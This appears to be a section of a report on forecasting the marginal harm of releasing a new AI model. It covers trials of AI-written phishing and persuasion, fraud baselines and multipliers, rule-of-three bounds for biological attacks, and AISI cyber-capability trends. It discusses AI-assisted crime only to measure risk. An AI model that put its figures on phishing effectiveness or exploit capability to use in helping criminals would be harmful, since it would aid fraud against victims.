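These trials weren't more rigorous for measured harms than for speculative ones. The laboratory study had more participants than the first phishing study, lasted much longer, and used assessors who didn't know which group each participant was in. The FBI has thousands of complaints about romance fraud, but the experiment most similar to it had 22 participants. The phishing and donation trials did produce clearer answers, but that's because the tasks differ in difficulty. Clicks and small gifts are common and quick to record, while very few novices can produce a virus. Researchers in a country with no fraud statistics could have run the same phishing experiments and obtained the same results.

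The trials are dated in much the same way, as the table shows. The large phishing study's code was published on 10 December 2025, so its models date from about then at the latest. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, gives 12 August 2026 as the date of the study's presentation.

| Trial | Models tested | Results published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 101 people | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | December 2024 | 6 months |
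| Phishing, 7,700 people | Available by December 2025 | August 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Donations, 2,888 people | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Laboratory biology, 153 people | Claude Opus 4, May 2025, to GPT-5, August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

The journal version of the first phishing study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, appeared in June 2026 with the same click rates, two years after Anthropic first released the model. Participants in the laboratory trial had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, so that result mostly reflects the older models.

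A developer could repeat the donation experiment with an unreleased model without waiting for publication, since each conversation took about ten minutes. The laboratory trial is harder to fit in before release because it took eight weeks, and the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for seven.

A trial that compares a new model with the internet alone measures the help from AI as a whole, including help that older models already provide. To estimate what one release would add, researchers should give the control group the best model that criminals can already use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that AI in search engines can reach a control group that is supposed to work without it. Giving the control group an older model avoids much of this problem.

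### A slope across many models

A trial of one old model provides little information about how much better a new one will be. Researchers can learn more by testing many models of varying capability and measuring how the effect changes with capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this for political persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults.

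Each participant gave an opinion on a political issue, discussed it with a model that tried to change their mind, and gave their opinion again. Seventeen models entered the comparison of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The largest had used more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

persuasion = constant + slope × log₁₀(training compute)

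Persuasion here is how many percentage points further opinions moved than in a control group. The slope is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Across all 17 models, the slope was 1.59 points, with an interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Among only the models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, it was 1.83 points.

A company with a new model that used ten times the compute of its predecessor could therefore start from an estimate of 1.6 to 1.8 extra points. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o in the study moved opinions by 11.8 points. The estimate is still an extrapolation, but it comes from a pattern across many models, and the company can check it by testing the new one. The results also came out fairly quickly, in July 2025, about four months after the newest version of GPT-4o that the researchers had tested.

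The estimate holds only if the line stays straight beyond the largest model in the study. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment with 24 models and 25,982 people, found that persuasion levelled off sharply as models grew. Its participants read one message each, while those in the later study had conversations. Larger models may gain more from a chance to respond to objections, in which case a slope measured in conversations would be wrong for phishing emails. There may also be a limit to how far anyone's opinion will move, however good the arguments.

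The new model's later training also has to resemble that of the models in the study. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Among models that had this further training from their own developers, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training, and found a gap of 3.5 points. According to their line, a gain that large would take more than a hundred times the compute. This seriously limits the slope's use in a release decision, because the model being considered will nearly always have had its developer's own later training.

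Even a correct slope doesn't give the marginal effect of a release. The same study took a small model that anyone can download and added a program that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. If swindlers can make a free model this persuasive, a large new one may help them less than its extra compute suggests.

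Nobody can fit such a slope to the Massachusetts laboratory trial, because participants could switch freely between models. A trial that assigned each person to one model would need many more people. The existing trial took about 22,000 hours of participants' time. With so few successes, each additional model would probably need a group at least as large as those in that trial.

### From participants to criminals and victims

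The people in these experiments differ from the people in real crimes in ways that can bias the results in either direction. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their older volunteers were unusually cautious because they knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days. In the earlier phishing trial, participants had given the researchers their university affiliation and field of work, which made it easier to write them convincing emails.

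Participants in the donation study were paying attention from the start because they had signed up for a paid survey. They talked to a stranger for ten minutes, whereas most people who receive an unexpected message from a stranger can ignore it. They were also deciding whether to donate to a well-known charity from a £1 bonus that the researchers had just given them. A person might easily give that away and still refuse to send their savings to an unfamiliar trading site.

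Would-be attackers also differ from the laboratory's novices. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, hide their work, or combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would face all these obstacles, so someone working alone would probably succeed less often than the participants did. But an attacker might also practise for years, get help from friends, or be much better at using AI than students with four hours of training.

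Results also may not carry over from one kind of persuasion to another. Personal details nearly tripled clicks in the large phishing experiment but added only 0.43 percentage points to political persuasion in the 2025 study. A company worried about phishing that knew only the second result would wrongly conclude that access to personal data hardly matters.

A trial also keeps almost everything except the use of AI the same, whereas people and companies can respond to a release. Banks can block more payments, email providers can improve their filters, and people may become suspicious of friendly strangers after enough of their friends lose money. Criminals will adapt in turn, so the effect in the first month after release may be very different from the effect a year later.

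Ethical rules limit how realistic the trials can be for both kinds of harm. Researchers can't take people's savings to test whether a scam works, so both of Heiding's phishing trials stopped at the click, and the link led to a survey or an explanation. A click doesn't always lead to a loss. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the study of older people told the researchers about a real scam in which his bank had declined the payment.

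Consent also makes phishing trials less realistic, because people who expect a fake email look for one. Heiding and colleagues hid the purpose of their 2024 study from participants and explained it afterwards. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) told participants that the phishing messages were simulated. Each participant could then compare several messages and explain their reactions, but the study couldn't estimate how often the messages would succeed in a real inbox.

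Code and data from these experiments could help criminals. The 7,700-person phishing study *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2025) restricts its code to official security institutions and academic collaborators, who must request it and pass an ethical review. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data behind their 2026 results but only 24 example conversations, partly because somebody could use the full set to train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can check the statistics, but they can't read most of the conversations to see how the AI persuaded people to give.

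## Extrapolating from earlier models, with and without a known baseline

Crime statistics, case reports, capability tests and experiments each give a company part of what it needs to estimate a model's harm before release. The company has to combine them and apply the result to a model that no outsider has used. It can start from a recorded total when estimating fraud, but it has no such total for biological weapons made by novices.

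### Fraud, with a recorded total

When a harm already happens, its expected level after a release is

level = baseline × multiplier

and the marginal effect is baseline × (multiplier − 1). As an illustration, take the $893 million that Americans reported losing in 2025 in complaints that mention AI. Suppose the company thinks its new model could leave these losses unchanged, triple them, or do anything in between. (The range for the multiplier is invented.) The level then lies between $0.9 billion and $2.7 billion a year, and the marginal effect between zero and $1.8 billion.

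The company knows from past data that it is dealing with a few billion dollars at most, not hundreds of billions. But the decision depends on the multiplier. If it is 1, fraud is no reason to hold the model back, but if it is 3, the release adds twice as much AI-related fraud as there was before.

Mistakes about the multiplier matter most when it is close to 1. If the true value is 1.1, the marginal effect is $89 million. A company that estimates 1.2 will expect $179 million, twice as much, although its estimate of the multiplier is only 9 per cent too high. A 9 per cent error in the baseline would change the marginal effect by only 9 per cent. In general, a percentage error in the multiplier m produces a percentage error in the marginal effect that is m / (m − 1) times as large. This factor is 11 when m is 1.1 but only 1.5 when m is 3.

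A single release probably multiplies losses from all internet crime by a number much nearer 1.1 than 3. All causes together have increased reported American losses by 21 to 33 per cent a year since 2022, and companies released many models in that time. So the multiplier is usually in the range where a good baseline helps the company least.

The $893 million is also a flawed baseline because it rises if a gang replaces its human writers with the new model and steals the same amount. It is better to apply the multiplier to all fraud of the relevant kind, whether or not it involved AI. Americans lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, so a multiplier of 1.1 would add $860 million a year.

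### A biological attack, with no recorded cases

For a novel harm, the record is a row of zeros, and there is a standard way to work out what a row of zeros is worth. Suppose that attacks happen independently of each other at a constant average rate of r per year. The probability of seeing none in t years is then e^(−rt). This probability falls to 5 per cent when rt is about 3, so a rate above 3/t would make such a quiet period quite surprising. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

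95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / (years without an event)

If three years have passed without an attack, the upper bound is about one attack a year. (Three years is an illustrative figure, roughly the time since capable chatbots became common.)

Three years without an attack rule out almost nothing anyone believes about this risk. People disagree about whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and in either case we would expect no attack in three years. To bring the upper bound down to one attack per century, we would need 300 years without one.

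The rule also assumes a constant rate, but the three years cover only earlier models. If the new model lets novices do something they could not do before, the rate changes on release. The earlier years without an event then stop counting, and even the weak bound of one a year no longer applies.

We can learn a little more by counting things that come before an attack, such as requests that a developer's classifiers blocked or novices who finished the early steps in a laboratory trial. But to forecast attacks from these counts, we have to estimate how often an attempt would get through the remaining steps, and nobody has a record of that.

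### How wide the two estimates are

Uncertainty about the baseline and uncertainty about the multiplier can be combined. Say that a quantity is "known within a factor of 2" if there is a 95 per cent chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. If the errors in two quantities are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their product is known within a factor of

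exp(√((ln a)² + (ln b)²))

where a and b are the factors for the two quantities.

The baseline for a novel harm is supposed to be zero. After several generations of models, nobody can be certain that it still is, because a model already in use might make the attack possible. The baseline is then a small expected loss that forecasters can only guess at. The inputs in the table are all illustrative.

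| Harm | Baseline known within | Multiplier known within | Level known within | Level, if the baseline were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 | 3 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Novel harm | 100 | 3 | 114 | 3 |

On these numbers, the fraud estimate is about 30 times as tight as the estimate for the novel harm, entirely because fraud has a known baseline. But perfect crime statistics would reduce the uncertainty in the fraud estimate only from a factor of 3.7 to a factor of 3, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the multiplier.

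A factor of 2 may be fair for reported fraud losses, but it is too small for actual losses, which the Consumer Federation of America estimates at about seven times the FBI's figure. If the baseline is known only within a factor of 7, the level is known only within a factor of 9.3. The errors may also not be independent. If a model makes a scam so convincing that victims never notice it, this lowers the recorded baseline and also hides the model's effect. If both errors always went in the same direction, the factors would multiply, to 6 for fraud (with a baseline factor of 2) and 300 for the novel harm.

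The marginal effect of a release is harder to estimate than the level of harm, because a multiplier known only within a factor of 3 may well be below 1. If the best estimate is 1.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 4.5. At 0.5, the release halves fraud losses, perhaps because banks use the model to spot suspicious payments. At 4.5, it adds three and a half times the existing losses. A company could therefore know last year's fraud losses exactly and still not know whether its model would increase or reduce them.

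### When an earlier case is a good guide

Extrapolation is an old problem in other fields. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because they can't test them on people, and governments try out a welfare programme in one town before they pay for it everywhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined the problem in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of the book, describes the main difficulty, which Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good guide to people, it seems we must already know how the chemical works in people, which would make the rat tests unnecessary.

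Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's running example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. To find out which animal humans resemble, toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage, while rats and humans don't, so the rat is the better guide. The toxicologists compared the stages where a difference was most likely, especially the late stages that every route to the disease has to pass through, so they never had to trace the whole process in humans.

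This suggests that, for a release decision, earlier models are a good guide to a new one under three conditions. The same causes must operate, so that criminals who use the new model steal in the same way as before. The relation between capability and harm must be stable, so that a given improvement in the model adds as much harm as it did last time. And the new model must not cross a threshold beyond which criminals can do something they couldn't do before.

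*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains why it isn't enough to account for only some of the differences between two settings. Economists often correct for differences in amounts. For example, if smaller classes help most where teachers are good, economists expect less benefit in a district with weaker teachers. But this correction fails if the cause works differently in the new setting. Extra lessons may help pupils in one district and harm them in another where classmates mock anyone who needs help. An AI company can likewise adjust its fraud estimate for more users or an older population, but it has no data to adjust for the first model that can hold a live video call.

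Fraud meets the condition about causes better than a biological attack does. Every investment scam has to pass through a known late stage, when the money leaves the victim's account. If a new model only writes better messages, past data on how often banks stop suspicious payments should still apply for a while. For a biological attack, researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but nobody has seen a novice complete all of them.

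Yet Khosrowi also distinguishes attributive from predictive extrapolation, and both harms call for the predictive kind. The aflatoxin case was attributive, since people had already eaten contaminated food, some had developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison was to blame. Predictive extrapolation is harder because it concerns an intervention that nobody has yet tried in the place that matters. His example is a programme that hands out free bed nets against malaria, which people in some places have used for fishing. No statistics from a region that has never had free nets can show whether people there would do the same.

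A release decision is predictive in this sense, whether the concern is fraud or weapons. Khosrowi advises looking for other kinds of evidence. One could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask local people what they would do with a net. For an AI model, capability tests are roughly equivalent to the mosquito test. Studying how offenders work, through case reports or interviews with convicted fraudsters, is the equivalent of asking local people. Khosrowi warns that people may misjudge or misreport what they would do, and fraudsters have more reason than most to lie.

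Steel uses the term simple induction for skipping this work and assuming that the next model will behave like the last one unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this awkwardly makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know, because someone who knows little will know of few differences. For example, a company that has never studied how gangs use its models would have no particular reason to doubt that the next release will be harmless.

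The intervention can also change the system the forecaster studied. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, nearly everybody gained. Then landowners, who had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and poor villagers lost wages. A forecaster who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have missed this. Banks, criminals and software firms will also reorganise their work around a powerful new model, and the old relation between capability and harm may no longer hold.

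### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) carried out the baseline and multiplier calculation for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly loss is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the damage per success. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

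The team took its baselines from past data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. It then collected estimates of how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, so for the other scenarios the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and told it to answer as five imaginary experts.

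With the best models of late 2025, the estimated loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. The estimates fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the attackers' way, and partly to the way they stated their uncertainty.

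The ransomware scenario is the most informative because both human and simulated experts assessed it. The two groups started from the same baseline, so they disagreed only about the multiplier. The human experts expected much larger increases in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed more among themselves about the number of attackers and the damage as the test tasks became harder, so they were least certain about the most capable models.

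A model that could solve every task in both tests was hypothetical when the team ran its simulations in October 2025. Six months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it. The estimates with the widest spread therefore became the relevant ones, at least for the quantities the team had tied to Cybench. Crime statistics for that period were still a year away.

The baselines were weak too. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims hide breaches to protect their reputation, and sources give very different values for the same statistic. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They defend publishing the numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. In the ransomware scenario, nobody would have noticed the gap between the two groups' estimates if both had merely called the increase "significant".

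The method assumes that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI, which overstates the harm if many don't bother to use it or can't get past the safeguards. Like the laboratory trial, it also compares AI with no AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one release. If existing models had doubled losses compared with a world without AI, and the new one would raise them to triple the no-AI level, the multiplier for the release would be 3 / 2, or 1.5.

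### A trend that changed twice in six months

A company could try to predict capability itself from the trend across earlier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

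In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. It then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above the two trends.

The difference between the two doubling times quickly becomes large:

growth over 12 months = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Task length grows 2.8-fold in one year and 8-fold in two if it doubles every 8 months, but 5.9-fold and 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A forecast based on the November estimate would have been too low within three months, and one updated with the February estimate would have been too low again by spring.

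AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is a good test of whether the line fits past data, but it did not make the forecast reliable, because neither of the new models was in the data. AISI says that the curve is not a prediction.

The measurements also have limits. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't say how much longer a task the model could complete. Human experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. AISI also limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do.

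Other measurements show the same direction, though not exactly the same pace. AISI used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that offensive cyber capability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Anyone who predicted in 2024 that models would get better at hacking was right, but it was much harder to predict how much better the next one would be, as the jump in exploit results between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also showed.

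Even a perfect forecast of task length would not predict crime, because nobody has shown that losses from crime double when task length doubles. The trend in task length helps predict a test result, but a developer can get that result more reliably by testing the finished model. The trend is more useful to governments and companies that have to prepare for models that don't exist yet.

### A judgement of low risk from 2024

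*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides the framework for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk that models with published weights add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. In six steps, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

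It helps to add to the formula an estimate of how defences would adapt, because a multiplier measured before anyone has responded to a new model may be too high a year later. Kapoor and colleagues also note that their framework doesn't settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits, and that it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

They applied the framework to two harms. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged that open models added considerable risk. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models made them much easier for unskilled people to produce, and people had been using the models this way for about two years. For automated detection of software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk to be low. This judgement covered only the search for flaws, and they wrote that other risks, such as malware, would need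 a separate analysis.

They gave several reasons for it. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated the search with an open model. They also stated their assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved.

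Since then, Google has said it believes criminals used an AI model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It did not identify the model, so we can't tell whether its weights were public. Mythos Preview, which provides the clearest evidence of a leap in ability, is a closed model. These events therefore cast doubt on the assumptions behind the February 2024 judgement about open models, but don't directly refute it. Defenders have had better access to Mythos Preview than criminals, but they could not repair flaws as fast as they found them, and Anthropic expected their lead to last a year at most.

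The 2024 judgement has held up better than a bare statement that the risk was low, because Kapoor and colleagues wrote down what it depended on and a reader in 2026 can see which parts to re-examine. But a company that assumed the risk was still low for the models of 2026 would have been badly wrong, and could not have learned this from a reliable count of past cyberattacks.

### Two forecasts of AI-enabled crime

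When a harm is recorded, people can check forecasts of it against the record. In 2024, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, a growth rate of 32 per cent a year. Kim (2024) reported the forecast on 7 June 2024 in *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts*. Deloitte used the FBI's categories of internet crime and assumed a growth rate for each type of fraud, so the FBI's figures are a fair test.

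At 32 per cent a year, losses would have reached $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion, less than 3 per cent below the projection. (Deloitte's start and end points imply 34 per cent a year, which would give $22.2 billion.) This is a good result compared with simpler projections. Extending the 2023 growth rate of 21 per cent would have given about $18 billion, and using the average growth since 2020 would have given about $26 billion.

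However, the forecast has been very accurate so far only if Deloitte was predicting all fraud, and it is far too high if Deloitte meant fraud committed with AI. Complaints that mention AI came to $893 million, about one twenty-fourth of the predicted amount. Deloitte must have meant all fraud, because its starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023. Some readers will have thought it meant only fraud committed with AI, since the whole article is about AI.

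So Deloitte got the level of losses about right, but this doesn't show whether it was right about AI. It singled out business email compromise as especially exposed, and thought this fraud could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted AI aggressively. Reported losses from this crime rose from $2.7 billion in 2022 to only about $3 billion in 2025. Criminals may not have adopted AI that aggressively, or companies may have learned to check payment requests by phone.

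The final result will be known in spring 2028, when the FBI should publish its figures for 2027. To reach $40 billion, losses would have to grow by 38 per cent in each of the two remaining years, faster than in any year since 2022. Deloitte's conservative scenario was about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update, and a rise of just over 5 per cent from the 2025 total would reach it.

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. The prediction about existing techniques has held up well, since none of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique. But the predicted increase in volume and impact is almost impossible to check, because the NCSC gave no figure and attacks could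 have increased for reasons unrelated to AI.

As Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI* describes, the NCSC also assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during the period, and warned that one could affect the development of malware and of exploits for unknown flaws. The two years ended in January 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. A forecaster who took the NCSC's success in January as proof that AI changes cybercrime only gradually would have had good reason to doubt that conclusion about three months later. The agency's next assessment, which runs to 2027, again expects AI to improve existing techniques rather than create "novel threat vectors".

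### How much a baseline is worth

These cases suggest that the two kinds of harm differ, because forecasters can check predictions about fraud against a recorded total but have no comparable check for biological attacks. The largest single-year rise in the FBI's figures since 2020 was 64 per cent, which makes it hard to defend a claim that one release will triple all internet fraud within a year.

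The feedback is limited, though, because we can use the FBI's total only to check predictions of how much fraud occurs, while the release decision depends on how much the new model multiplies it. To check that multiplier, we would need to know how much fraud there would have been without the new model, which no agency can record. So Deloitte's forecast for 2027 could be exactly right even if AI had no effect on fraud.

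There is also a reason why history can't put a ceiling on the multiplier. Many attacks fail because of one difficult step. Suppose an intruder has to complete four steps and succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each of three of them, but only 2 per cent of the time at the fourth. (These figures are invented.) The chance of completing the attack is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.015

Earlier models that made the three easy steps perfectly reliable would have raised an attack's chance of success to 2 per cent, less than 1.4 times what it was before. A new model that raises the fourth step's success rate from 2 to 50 per cent, and changes nothing else, multiplies the number of successful attacks by 25. Someone who looked only at the history of attacks would have seen years of small effects and expected another.

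The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study reasoned this way about attacks on large infrastructure. They thought the models of 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the test tasks probably could. Writing exploits is also where Mythos Preview improved most, so we have a specific reason to think that a difficult step in some cyberattacks has become easier.

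A company can still estimate the most that a new model could raise an attack's success rate if it has evidence about each step. Perfecting a step that already succeeds 90 per cent of the time can raise the success rate of the whole attack by 11 per cent at most, while perfecting one that succeeds 2 per cent of the time can raise it fifty-fold. The company should therefore find the hardest step and test whether the new model makes it easier. In investment fraud, human workers already carry out every step thousands of times a day, so a sudden jump in the success rate is less likely, but the model could still greatly increase the number of attempts.

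The same method works for biological weapons, for which a company mostly has step-by-step results like those from the Massachusetts laboratory. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues found that public data on how often individual steps succeed are rare. Even a large count of completed crimes doesn't supply those rates, so the harm with the longer record doesn't always have the better evidence about bottlenecks.

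Better evidence narrows the estimate of either harm, but it doesn't make the harm larger or more urgent, just as a disease doesn't become more dangerous when a hospital starts keeping better records of it. A harm's urgency depends on its size, how soon it could happen, and whether anyone could stop or repair it afterwards, for example by tightening a model's safeguards once the first victims come forward.

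Weaker evidence can be a reason for more concern. Suppose the best guess for the yearly harm from a release is the same for fraud and for a novel harm, and each true value is as likely to be above the guess as below it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the factors of 3.7 and 114 from the table, the average possible harm is 1.25 times the best guess for fraud and about 18 times the best guess for the novel harm. The novel harm has the higher average because its wider range includes some enormous losses, and no loss can be below zero to offset them.

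That argument needs care, because anyone could make a danger look bigger by claiming to know less about it. The factor of 18 depends almost entirely on the probability of the very largest losses, which is what forecasters know least about. A decision-maker should therefore ask specifically how the worst outcomes would come about and which step the new model would make easier. They could usefully ask the same of someone who predicts that fraud will triple.
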